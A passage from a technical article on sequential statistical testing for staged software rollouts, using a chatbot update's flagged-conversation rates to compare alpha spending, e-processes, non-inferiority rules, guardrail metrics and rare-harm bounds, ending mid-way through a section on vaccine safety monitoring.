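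The first two days of the ramp contribute less than 8% of the planned information, so both functions make it hard to stop on those days. That is sensible for detecting small differences, but the canary stage is meant to catch large ones. For the tenfold increase in the first section, with about 200 flagged conversations against 20 on day 1, NIST's formula gives a z of about 12. The O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary is 17, so the rollout would continue under this rule. Stopping it would take about 340 flagged conversations against 20.

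No sensible team would continue with such figures, and the normal approximation is unreliable for probabilities that small anyway. The Haybittle–Peto rule avoids the problem. With a threshold of 3 on the first three days, the team would stop the rollout at once if it saw the tenfold increase, and the last threshold would rise only from 1.645 to 1.67. A team can also write its own spending function that allots more of the error to the first days, as long as it does so before seeing any results.

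### Changes to the timetable

Suppose the team decides to add a look at midday on day 4. If traffic is even, each group has had 510,000 conversations by then, and the information fraction is 0.67. Pocock-type spending allows a total of 0.038 at that point. The added look uses 0.015 of the 0.027 that was available for the end of the day, leaving 0.012.

The midday boundary is 2.01, and the last boundary rises from 1.84 to 1.99. For the milder harm, the chance of an alarm by the end of day 4 falls from 83% to about 81%. But z would be above the midday boundary in about 60% of rollouts with that harm, and each stop at midday instead of the evening would prevent about 50 flagged conversations. Under O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the added look would use 0.016 and leave 0.033.

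The timing of a look can change even when the number of looks does not. *Sequential Analysis* gives the example of a study that planned to look after 66, 132 and 198 people but could not do the first analysis until it had 76. The recalculated significance level for that look was 2.53% instead of 2.26%, because the spending function allows more of the total error rate to be used when more data are available. The level for the second look fell from 2.17% to 2.04%, and the level for the last look hardly changed.

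The same study then ended with 206 people instead of the planned 198. Alpha spending lets its researchers include everyone in the analysis. Without it, they might have been tempted to choose between the planned sample and the full one based on which gave the better result. They account for the alpha used at the first two looks and assign the rest to the last, which they test at a level of 2.08% instead of 2.16%. A chatbot team would do the same if traffic on day 4 exceeded the plan.

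### Looks prompted by the results

This flexibility is valid only if the decision to look does not depend on the results so far. The team may add a look because an engineer will be away in the evening, but not because z was close to the boundary the day before.

For example, suppose the update is harmless but z on day 3 was 2.0, just short of the boundary of 2.10. Adding the midday look raises the chance of a false alarm on day 4 from 20% to 26%, even though the last boundary is stricter. If z on day 3 was 0, the added look lowers the chance from 1.2% to 0.8%. Averaged over all the values z could have had on day 3, the false alarm rate is the same with or without the look. But a team that adds the look only after a high z raises its overall rate, because the decreases at low z no longer offset the increases.

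In this example the damage is small. A team that adds the midday look whenever it increases the chance of an alarm, which is when z on day 3 is above about 1.05, has a total false alarm rate of about 5.2% instead of 5%. It is worse if the team checks the figures at midday regardless and records the check as a look only when z exceeds 2.01. If z is lower, it leaves the evening threshold at 1.84 as though nobody had looked. The rate is then about 5.7%. (These rates come from numerical integration with the correlations between looks.)

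So a team that added a look because it was worried can still use its test if it counts the look and recalculates the boundaries. Extending a test because of its results can do much more damage. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that if a trial changes its target sample size in response to the estimated effect, an analysis that ignores this can more than double the type I error. A team that keeps an update at 50% of traffic for a few more days because z is nearly high enough is doing something similar, and needs a method designed for extending tests based on their results.

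### What drug regulators require

The ICH draft guideline covers adaptive designs, which allow planned changes to a trial after an interim analysis. A group sequential design is one of the simplest examples. Under the draft, the company running the trial should specify in advance the number and timing of the interim analyses and the rule for acting on them. The boundaries for stopping because a treatment works must control the type I error.

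ICH doesn't recommend particular boundaries because its draft leaves out specific statistical methods. It accepts approaches that allow a look to happen earlier or later than planned, for example so that the data monitoring committee can meet on a fixed date. Alpha spending allows this. ICH also recommends that rules for stopping a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit be non-binding, so that continuing anyway does not raise the type I error.

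ICH also discourages very early looks. A trial that stops early because the treatment seems to work has fewer patients and less follow-up from which to learn about side effects, so it expects the first look to come late enough for a proper safety assessment. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot team that looks early to find harm. Regulators are mainly concerned about approving useless drugs, so their strictness about early stopping protects future patients. In a test for harm, the same strictness would keep users on a faulty version for longer.

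The draft has not replaced existing regional guidance, which remains valid until ICH agrees a final version. In the United States, that includes the FDA's own 2019 guidance on adaptive designs. ICH released the draft for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) followed in September, marked as a draft and "not for implementation". ICH's Assembly, which adopts final guidelines, met in June 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the adoption of an annex on good clinical practice and does not mention E20. The Assembly is next due to meet on 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

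Drug companies generally welcomed the draft ICH E20 guideline but objected to its demand that they justify an adaptive design and compare it with alternatives, including non-adaptive designs. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and industry groups told the European Medicines Agency that this seems to take more effort than justifying an ordinary trial. The burden may be modest for a plain group sequential design. According to the draft, a carefully planned interim analysis, with suitable stopping rules and an independent committee, may add very little uncertainty to a trial.

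## Tests that allow a look at any time

Alpha spending lets the chatbot team change the timing of its looks, but the team must still name a planned total and may not add a look because of the results. A team needs a test without those conditions if its software checks a release every minute or if it may want to keep an update at 50% for another week. Such tests grew out of Wald's work in the 1940s.

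### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test compares two exact hypotheses after every observation. Suppose the team knew that the old version's rate is 2 flagged conversations per 1,000, and wanted to find out whether the new version's rate is 2 or 2.5. The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data so far at a rate of 2.5 divided by their probability at a rate of 2. Each flagged conversation multiplies the ratio by 2.5/2, or 1.25. Each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.9975/0.998, or about 0.9995, so it takes about 445 of them to cancel one flagged conversation.

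The test has two boundaries. If α is the permitted false alarm rate and β the permitted rate of missed harm, they are approximately

upper: (1 − β)/α  lower: β/(1 − α)

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the team reverses the release when the ratio reaches 18 and accepts the update when it falls to 0.105. By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 41,000 conversations with the new version if the update is harmful and 37,000 if it is harmless. A single analysis with the same error rates needs about 76,000. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

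In a real rollout, neither hypothesis is likely to be exactly true, because the old version's rate changes from day to day and the harm could be any size.

### Betting against a harmless update

The likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money. If the true rate is 2 per 1,000, the average multiplier per conversation is 0.002 × 1.25 + 0.998 × (0.9975/0.998) = 1, so each conversation is a fair bet. The money grows on average only if the true rate is above 2 per 1,000.

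Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, describe a bet that doesn't require knowing the old version's rate. The bettor takes one conversation from each group and stakes a fraction λ of current wealth on the new version doing worse. Wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if the filter flags only the new version's conversation, multiplied by 1 − λ if it flags only the old version's, and unchanged if it flags both or neither. When the two versions have the same rate, whatever that rate is, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the bet is fair. When the new version is better, the bet loses money on average.

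Here is a short run that starts with a wealth of 1 and uses λ = 0.11. It leaves out the hundreds of pairs between those shown in which nothing changes.

| Flagged conversation | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| New version | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Old version | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| New version | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| New version | 1.11 | 1.35 |

The test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. With the expected counts for the harmful update, 25 flagged conversations against 20, wealth would be 1.3 at the end of day 1 and 5.3 at the end of day 2. It would reach 20 during day 3, after about 107,000 pairs.

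The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in his 1939 thesis, according to the short history in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). If wealth starts at 1, can never be negative and no bet is favourable under the null hypothesis, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with a wealth of 1, bet against a different harmless update, and quit on reaching 20. The bets are fair, and choosing when to quit can't make them profitable, so the gamblers' expected total wealth is never more than 1,000. Since no gambler's wealth can fall below zero, at most 50 of them, on average, can hold 20 or more. This limit holds however many rounds they play, so the probability that a gambler ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

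The fraction λ determines which harms the test finds quickly. Sokolova and Sokolov give the value that makes wealth grow fastest for a specified harm:

λ = (a − b)/(a + b)

where a is the probability that the filter flags only the new version's conversation and b the probability that it flags only the old version's. For 2.5 against 2 per 1,000, this gives the 0.11 above. For the tenfold increase it gives 0.82. A team that bet 0.82 would catch a tenfold increase after about 350 pairs instead of 1,600, but either is early on day 1. Against the smaller harm, the same bet would usually lose nearly everything, because one loss leaves only 18% of the money and the wins are not frequent enough to make up for it. The team may change λ as it learns, provided that it sets each stake before seeing the outcome.

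### E-processes, p-values and confidence sequences

This kind of wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. If the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, such as every rate the two versions might share, this limit must hold for all of them.

An e-process also gives an anytime-valid p-value, which is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far. If wealth peaks at 5.3 and then falls to 3, the p-value stays at 0.19. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this p-value ever falls to 5% or below is at most 5%. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that nobody ever observes the highest wealth over all time. The highest wealth so far can't exceed it, so the p-value is conservative.

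A team can run the same kind of test for every possible difference between the versions, not only zero. At each look, the differences that no test has yet rejected form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a confidence sequence. Unlike ordinary 95% intervals, the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true difference.

### The mixture test and its interval

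A gambler who doesn't know the size of the harm can divide the starting money among several bettors, each of whom assumes a different size. Their combined wealth is still an e-process. The mixture sequential probability ratio test does this with infinitely many bettors and usually divides the money according to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the mixing variance. For normally distributed estimates, the combined wealth is

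exp[z²r / (2(1 + r))] / √(1 + r), where r = τ²/s²

and s is the standard error at that look. Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for the differences that the test would not reject gives the confidence sequence

observed difference ± s × √[(1 + 1/r)(ln(1 + r) + 2 ln(1/α))]

Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* that an anytime-valid confidence interval has the same centre as an ordinary one and also extends a multiple of the standard error to either side. The multiple depends on the sample size instead of staying at 1.96.

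The mixing variance τ² determines the sample size at which the multiple is smallest. For a 95% sequence, the minimum is 3.03, when r is about 8.2. A larger τ² moves this minimum to a smaller sample, which suits tests looking for large effects.

| Data so far, relative to the amount with the smallest multiple | Multiple of the standard error |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9 |
| 1/10 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
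| 100 | 3.6 |

When tuning the test, it is safer to underestimate the amount of data than to overestimate it. A team that collects ten times as much as it expected loses little precision, but one that collects a tenth as much gets a noticeably wider interval.

### The price of unlimited looks

The anytime-valid interval is at best 55% wider than an ordinary interval from the same data, so it needs 2.4 times as many observations to reach the same width. An interval based on Pocock's boundary for five looks is 23% wider than the ordinary one, and one based on the last O'Brien–Fleming boundary is 4% wider.

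The chatbot team can measure how much more harm it would miss by using a test that allows a look at any time. Suppose the team uses a mixing standard deviation (τ) of 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 and gives all the starting money to bettors who assume an increase, so that the test reacts only to harm. The table compares this test with two earlier rules, all with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%. As before, the larger harm adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 and the milder one adds 0.2.

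| Rule | Thresholds for z, days 1 to 4 | Larger harm stopped by day 2 | Larger harm stopped by day 3 | Average extra flagged conversations (larger harm) | Milder harm detected by day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock-type spending | 3.06, 2.55, 2.10, 1.84 | 27% | 97% | 109 | 83% |
| Mixture test | 3.64, 2.80, 2.81, 2.94 | 20% | 89% | 137 | 45% |
| One analysis on day 4 | 1.645 | 0% | 0% | 380 | 87% |

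The mixture test is a poor choice when the team takes only four looks. It would stop about 0.6% of harmless updates, well below the permitted 5%, because the rest of that allowance is reserved for looks the team never takes. The test also misses more than half of the milder harms.

A test that allows a look at any time has an advantage when software checks the data continuously and can halt the release at once. More than half of the rollouts with the larger harm would then stop within about 122,000 conversations per group, a third of the way through day 3, after at most about 61 extra flagged conversations. Hourly looks with alpha spending would also stop many of these rollouts early, but that test has to end at the planned total.

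Much of the power these tests lose comes from allowing testing to continue without limit, rather than from frequent looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) cites a 2015 result by Silva and Kulldorff that every group sequential test has a fully sequential counterpart that is uniformly better at stopping early. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) measure the loss from leaving the end open, using a test of whether a coin comes up heads 60% of the time instead of 50%. Within 150 tosses, the threshold of 20 falsely rejects a fair coin in only 2.95% of cases and detects the biased one in 64%. If the tester commits to stopping at 150 tosses, the threshold can drop to 13.2, which raises the false rejection rate to 4.99% and the power to 71%. Testing beyond 150 tosses at this lower threshold could break the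 5% guarantee.

### Published comparisons

Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a two-arm trial with a yes-or-no outcome and 20 equally spaced looks, at a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. An O'Brien–Fleming-like boundary had 86.1% power and the betting test 72.3%, although both stopped after about 140 patients per arm on average when the treatment worked. Under continuous monitoring, the betting test did better. They recommend group sequential methods when the looks are fixed in advance and betting when unplanned looks are likely.

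Knowing the effect size in advance matters at least as much. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) considered 100 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary z-test run once, after all 100 observations, has 91% power. A sequential likelihood ratio test has 79% power if the tester knows the true mean in advance, but 47% if the test has to estimate it as the data arrive.

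These figures compare tests with the same maximum sample, which favours the test that always uses all of it. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) instead gave each test enough data to reach the same power. The anytime-valid tests needed a larger maximum sample, but they often stopped early, so their average sample was no larger than the fixed test's and sometimes smaller. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found that, in survey experiments with moderate effects and sample sizes, the chance of stopping early was often at least 50% and the average saving was often above 25%. If the true effect was 25% larger than the researchers had planned for, the test saved more than 20% of the planned sample on average. As with group sequential designs, all of these savings require a real effect.

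The choice of anytime-valid test also matters. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) ran 10,000 simulations with no real differences. Repeated looks at an ordinary 95% interval produced a false positive in 16.38% of them, while an anytime-valid interval that assumed only the range of the data produced none. That is well within the guarantee, but it suggests that the interval was much wider than necessary.

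### Predicting the final verdict

Koning and van Meer avoid the loss of power by starting from the ordinary test. At each look they calculate the probability that the test will reject at its planned end if the null hypothesis is true for all the remaining data. For a one-sided z-test this probability is

Q = 1 − Φ[(c − √t × z)/√(1 − t)]

where t is the information fraction and c the threshold for the final analysis. Q starts at α and, under the null hypothesis, is as likely to gain as to lose on average. Dividing it by α therefore gives a gambler's wealth that starts at 1. The difficulty is that this wealth reaches 1/α only when Q is 1, which for normal data happens only at the end. Their test keeps the full power of the z-test, but it cannot formally reject early.

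If Q is between 0 and 1, the team can use it as the significance level of a new test on fresh data. For example, if z is 2.0 at the end of day 3, Q is 0.28. The team could then replace the planned day 4 with a new test of any length at a level of 28%, and the total false alarm rate would remain 5%. A team can validly extend a test this way in response to its results, as long as it makes the switch before the original test ends.

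Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, allow early rejection by making the final test slightly stricter. If its error rate is 4.75% instead of 5%, the team can reject as soon as Q reaches 0.95, because 0.95/0.0475 is 20. The idea goes back to a 1982 method called stochastic curtailment. Holmes and Walker extend it to tests for which Q is not a fair game, such as the t-test, by finding the threshold through simulation. Simulation also gives a less cautious threshold for the z-test, 0.88 instead of 0.95.

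In their main example, a one-sided test with 500 planned observations and 90% power, the stricter final test lowers the power to 89.5%. Adding nine observations restores it to 90%. If the effect is real, the test stops after 400 observations on average, 20% fewer than planned, and they report reductions of around 25% in other settings. They also replayed the data from a trial of aspirin in 19,397 stroke patients. Q crossed 0.95 after 7 of the 15 months, and stopping then would have led to the same conclusion as the full analysis.

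For a true effect of 0.13 standard deviations, Holmes and Walker report a power of 90% for the fixed test, 91% for their own test with a maximum of 510 observations, and 44% for an e-process. The 44% exaggerates the difference because their formula for the e-process has a mixing variance of 1, which suits effects several times larger than 0.13. By a rough calculation, a one-sided mixture test tuned for 510 observations would have a power of about 70%. That is still a substantial loss, but the mixture test allows the experiment to continue past the planned end, which Holmes and Walker's test does not.

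Their method is less suitable for a ramp like the chatbot's, where most of the data arrive on the last day. With a threshold of 0.88 for Q, the team would need a z of 25 on day 1, 10 on day 2 and 4.5 on day 3. It would detect the milder harm in 86% of rollouts by day 4. But it would stop only a third of the rollouts with the larger harm by day 3, and there would be nearly 300 extra flagged conversations on average. The tenfold increase, with a z of about 12 on day 1, would not stop the release that day. A lower threshold for Q allows earlier stops but reduces power. In Holmes and Walker's example, a threshold of 0.1 reduces the average sample to 244 and the power to 82%.

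### When the guarantee fails, and what it leaves out

Ville's inequality requires that no bet be favourable under the null hypothesis, and correlated conversations break this condition. Suppose a user in the new group keeps returning to a subject that triggers the filter. After the first flagged conversation, a second flagged conversation from the same user is more likely than average, so the next bets that the new version is doing worse are favourable even if the two versions are equally good.

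Underestimating the variance causes the same problem for the mixture test. If the true variance is twice what the formula assumes, the chatbot team's z-values will be 41% too large. With four looks, the team would then stop about 6% of harmless updates instead of 0.6%, and 6% is more than the test is supposed to allow even with unlimited looks. The team can treat each user as one observation or use a variance estimate that accounts for the correlation, as Uber's engineers did. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* notes that the normal approximation may not hold in small samples, so the mixture test's guarantee is not strict there. The bet on pairs doesn't need this approximation and remains exact for rare harms if the pairs are independent.

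The guarantee also does not limit the rate of missed harm. A test that never rejects satisfies it, as does one with stakes so badly chosen that wealth shrinks while the rollout harms users. Sokolova and Sokolov therefore recommend simulating the power of a betting strategy before using it, as one would for a group sequential boundary.

A test with only an upper boundary may also never end. For a harmless update, wealth usually drifts towards zero, and in at least 95% of cases it never reaches 20. Wald's test avoids this with its lower boundary, but that boundary requires an exact alternative to reject. For a test without an exact alternative, Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running a second e-process in the opposite direction. In a rollout, it would test the hypothesis that the harm exceeds the tolerance, the largest worsening the company has agreed to accept. The team could accept the update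 when the second e-process's wealth reached its own threshold, or when the whole confidence sequence lay below the tolerance.

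## What the absence of an alarm shows

On day 1, the chatbot update that adds 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 has an 80% chance of raising no alarm in a one-sided harm test with a threshold of 1.645, so a team that sees no alarm that evening has learned very little. Spotify classes such results as "no learning". According to InfoQ (2025), it calls a neutral result "unpowered" if any key metric had too little data. It learns something from about 64% of its experiments, while only about 12% are wins.

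### Two rules for widening a rollout

Teams often confuse two rules for widening. Under the no-detected-harm rule, they widen exposure unless the data show harm. Under the non-inferiority rule, they widen it only after the data have ruled out harm beyond the tolerance. If d is the observed increase in harm and s its standard error, the rules are

no detected harm: widen if d − 1.645 × s ≤ tolerance

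non-inferiority: widen if d + 1.645 × s ≤ tolerance

The left-hand sides are the lower and upper 95% limits for the true increase. The harm test in the earlier sections is the no-detected-harm rule with a tolerance of zero.

The two formulas differ by one sign, which greatly changes the chance that a worse model passes. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a model that is truly worse than the old one by 0.20, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule passes this model if the observed worsening is at most 0.214, which has a probability of about 0.558. To pass the non-inferiority rule, the model would have to look better than the old one by at least 0.114, which is more than three standard errors from the truth and has a probability of about 0.00083.

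With a quarter of the data, the standard error would be 0.20, and the no-detected-harm rule would pass the same model 81% of the time. A team that uses this rule can therefore make a bad update easier to release by collecting less data. At a single look, the non-inferiority rule passes an update that is worse than the tolerance allows at most 5% of the time, however small the sample, provided the standard error is correct.

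For the chatbot, suppose the company accepts up to 0.3 more flagged conversations per 1,000, or 300 more a day at full traffic. The harmful update adds 0.5 per 1,000. The table treats each day as a single look. The last column gives the smallest increase that the team would have a 90% chance of ruling out if the update were harmless.

| Look | Harmful update raises no alarm | Harmful update passes non-inferiority | Harmless update passes non-inferiority | Increase the team can rule out, per 1,000 |
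|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80% | 2.5% | 12% | 1.85 |
| Day 2 | 38% | 0.8% | 31% | 0.75 |
| Day 3 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 78% | 0.36 |
| Day 4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99% | 0.21 |

The two rules give very different results for the harmful update on the first two days, when the team decides whether to expose many more people, but nearly the same results by day 3.

### What proof costs

The non-inferiority rule also holds back good updates. A harmless chatbot update would need about 380,000 conversations per group for a 90% chance of passing, which would take 38 days at 1% of traffic. A team that required every update to pass before leaving the canary stage would release very few.

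Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with small neural networks that read handwritten digits. In one experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the candidates failed certification in all five runs. The test used only 35 to 37 images per digit, a tolerance of 3 percentage points and a cautious bound based only on the range of the scores. To pass under that bound, an update would have had to improve by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible for a model that is already about 95% accurate. An update with no observed difference would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass. A less cautious test would have needed fewer, but 36 images per digit are too few for a 3-point tolerance under any reasonable method.

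A staged rollout can avoid this problem by starting with a looser tolerance and tightening it as exposure grows. Suppose the chatbot team requires proof that the increase is below 2 per 1,000 on day 1, 0.8 on day 2, 0.4 on day 3 and 0.3 on day 4. Because fewer conversations are exposed early on, an increase just within each limit would cause 100 extra flagged conversations on day 2, 160 on day 3, 200 on day 4 and 300 on each day after that. About one harmless update in six would fail at least one of these checks and have to wait for more data.

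Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are bad. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested an even stricter rule on retrained prediction models. The rule accepted an update only if the lower limit of the improvement exceeded a minimum margin. When any positive validation result was enough, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the old model. The stricter rule cut this share to at most 1.7%. Most of the mistakes were updates with small apparent gains. Among accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were no real improvement.

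Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, found less reason for such checks in software that detects network attacks. Validating a retrained model before using it helped when that model had less training data than the old one, but brought no average benefit when the two had comparable data. In 13 replays of real traffic, always deploying the retrained model did no net harm. These results are averages, so a company may still want proof if a single bad release could do severe damage.

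### Looks that stop and looks that widen

When a look can only stop the rollout, repeated looks make false alarms more likely. They also make it less likely that a harmful update will be missed, because it is missed only if no look stops the rollout.

The next table shows this for the chatbot's harm test, with the same larger and milder harms as before (0.5 and 0.2 extra flagged conversations per 1,000).

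| Harm test | False alarms | Larger harm stopped by day 2 | Average extra flagged conversations (larger harm) | Milder harm missed by day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look on day 4, threshold 1.645 | 5% | 0% | 380 | 13% |
| Four looks, threshold 1.645 | 16% | 65% | 62 | 10% |
| Four looks, threshold 2.19 | 5% | 43% | 93 | 25% |

Raising the threshold from 1.645 to 2.19 brings the false alarm rate back to 5%, but it delays the response to real harm. With this correction, the larger harm produces an average of 31 more flagged conversations before the team responds, and the team misses the milder harm more than twice as often. If a needless rollback wastes only an afternoon, the company may reasonably prefer the uncorrected test and its 16% false alarm rate.

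Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, measured the same loss in a simulation for Spotify's experimentation platform. They chose a worsening that a single test would have detected 80% of the time. With corrected thresholds, the detection rate was 74% with 10 looks and 73% with 100, so frequent monitoring reduced detection only slightly more than occasional monitoring.

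Looks that can only widen exposure have the opposite effect. Suppose the ramp follows its timetable, but the team may release the update to everyone at the first look where it passes the non-inferiority test. An update whose harm is exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing at any one look and about a 16% chance of passing at at least one of the four. The extra looks raise the rate of false release, so the team can't justify them as caution. Raising the z threshold from 1.645 to 2.19 would return the rate to 5%, but it would also lower the chance that a harmless update passes on day 3 from 78% to 59%.

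When an update must pass a check at every stage, its chance of reaching full release by mistake is no greater than its chance of passing the last check. But if the team holds a failed update at the same stage and retests it each day until it passes, each retest gives it another chance to pass by mistake. Those repeated tests need a correction, such as alpha spending or a confidence sequence.

A team can use both kinds of look in one rollout, with a separate error rate for each. In the Spotify simulation, allowing a stop for harm at any of 100 looks reduced the share of harmless changes that passed the final non-inferiority test only from 80.1% to 79.3%.

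### Several measures at once

If the chatbot team tests each of its five measures at the 5% level and stops the rollout when any of them worsens significantly, the chance of a false alarm at a single look is 23%, assuming the measures are independent. Testing each measure at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5%, but it lowers the chance of detecting the larger harm on day 2 from 62% to 35%.

If the update must pass a non-inferiority test on all five measures, the team can keep the 5% level for each. An unacceptable update is beyond the tolerance on at least one measure, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that measure. Its chance of passing all five tests is therefore also at most 5%, however the measures are related.

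The extra measures reduce power instead. If the measures are independent and each test has 80% power, a harmless update passes every test only 33% of the time with five measures and 11% with ten. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted rate of missed passes among the tests. For an overall power of 80% with five measures, each test needs 96% power, which requires about 87% more data. To their knowledge, the literature on online experiments had not discussed this correction.

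Spotify combines both kinds of test in its rule for releasing a change:

- at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, must improve significantly
- every guardrail metric must pass a non-inferiority test
- no metric may show significant deterioration
- no check on the quality of the experiment may fail

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule 100,000 times in each of several settings, with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality checks. They ran the deterioration and quality tests 10 times during each experiment. When the metrics were independent and nothing had changed, at least one success or guardrail metric falsely showed deterioration in 39.9% of experiments without the correction and 3.5% of those with it.

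For a change that truly improved all the success metrics and harmed none, the uncorrected rule recommended release in only 25.5% of cases. Correcting the false positive rates alone raised this to 32.3%. Also enlarging the experiment to give every required test enough power raised it to 85.9%.

Applying the usual correction for false alarms to the no-detected-harm rule can make the rule more likely to pass a harmful update. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update on 1, 8 and 32 slices (separate groups of test cases, such as languages or tasks), with harm slightly beyond the tolerance in one slice. They divided the permitted false alarm rate among the slices, so adding slices raised the standard of proof for harm in each.

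| Slices | Harmful update released: no detected harm | Harmful update released: non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% |

The percentages for the no-detected-harm rule look worse than they are because the harm was only a tenth larger than the tolerance, and the two would be hard for any test to distinguish. The important result is the direction of the change: when a team adds slices to be thorough and then corrects for them, a harm in one slice is more likely to go unnoticed.

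Despite this weakness, Spotify also allows guardrails with only a test for deterioration. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find deterioration is not evidence of its absence. They accept this limitation because a non-inferiority test requires someone to choose a tolerance, which makes setup harder for people without statistical training. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* advises teams to begin with the simpler test and add tolerances later. That is reasonable for a metric like minutes of podcasts played, where a small undetected decline does little damage, but not for one that tracks severe harm.

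Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* explains that guardrails tested only for deterioration do not affect the required sample size. This means that nobody has checked whether the experiment is large enough to detect the deterioration. Some experimenters leave metrics out of the non-inferiority tests because the required samples are too large. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that if those metrics still influence the decision, its error rates are no longer controlled.

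Both tests can also be significant for the same measure. On day 4, there is about a 26% chance that the milder chatbot harm of 0.2 per 1,000 will test as significantly above zero and significantly below the tolerance of 0.3. The update is then worse than the old version, but by an amount the company said it would accept. Under Spotify's rule, the company still would not release it. Schultzberg and colleagues defend the double test as protection against tolerances that are too generous, but a team should decide in advance which result takes precedence.

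### Harms that have not appeared at all

A severe harm may be so rare that neither group has a single case. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the limit is roughly

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies it to the chatbot and shows how likely a one-in-a-million harm is to have appeared at least once.

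| Look | Conversations without an event | 95% upper limit | Chance that a one-in-a-million harm has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1% |
| Day 2 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 6% |
| Day 3 | 260,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 23% |
| Day 4 | 760,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 53% |

Having observed no harm by day 4 is thus compatible with a harm that would occur four times a day after full release. A harm that occurs in one in a million conversations has about an even chance of appearing at least once during the first four days, and would occur about once a day after full release. The team would need three million conversations with the new version for a 95% chance of seeing it.

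These limits need no correction for repeated looks. A record without events on day 4 was also without events on days 1 to 3, so later looks add no new ways to be wrong. For any true rate, the chance that any of the limits is too low is therefore at most about 5%. Zhang and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7. Their certification method released no harmful model in 4,000 simulated trials, and they report an upper limit of 0.092% on the risk instead of claiming it was zero.

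The calculation assumes that the team would notice every event. If the filter catches only half of the severe cases, the day 4 limit doubles to about 1 in 127,000. The calculation also assumes that the first 760,000 conversations resemble later ones. The team may have seen no cases of a harm because it occurs only in a language, season or task that those conversations did not cover.

A comparison between groups of equal size needs several events before it can show a difference in safety. If the versions are equally safe, each event is as likely to occur in one group as in the other. The probability that four events all occur in the new group is 6.25%, so it takes five to reach the 5% level. For a harm of one in a million that the old version never causes, five events would take about five million conversations with the new version. The team needs fewer events if long experience with the old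 version has shown how rare such events normally are.

### How vaccine monitoring finds rare harms

Vaccine safety researchers have that kind of experience, because they know roughly how many seizures or nerve disorders to expect without a vaccine. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink has combined data from several health insurers and care providers since 1990. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, it added rapid cycle analysis in 2005, in which researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data soon after a vaccine comes into use.

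The common method is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Wald's test requires an exact alternative, such as a doubled risk, whereas MaxSPRT uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the steps. At each look, the researchers calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting risk and no increase, and set it to zero if there is no excess. They declare a signal as soon as this logarithm exceeds a critical value calculated before surveillance began.

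If c is the number of cases observed and u the number expected from the background rate, the usual model for rare events gives

log likelihood ratio = c × ln(c/u) − (c − u)

when c is larger than u. Suppose that researchers expect half a case a month. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

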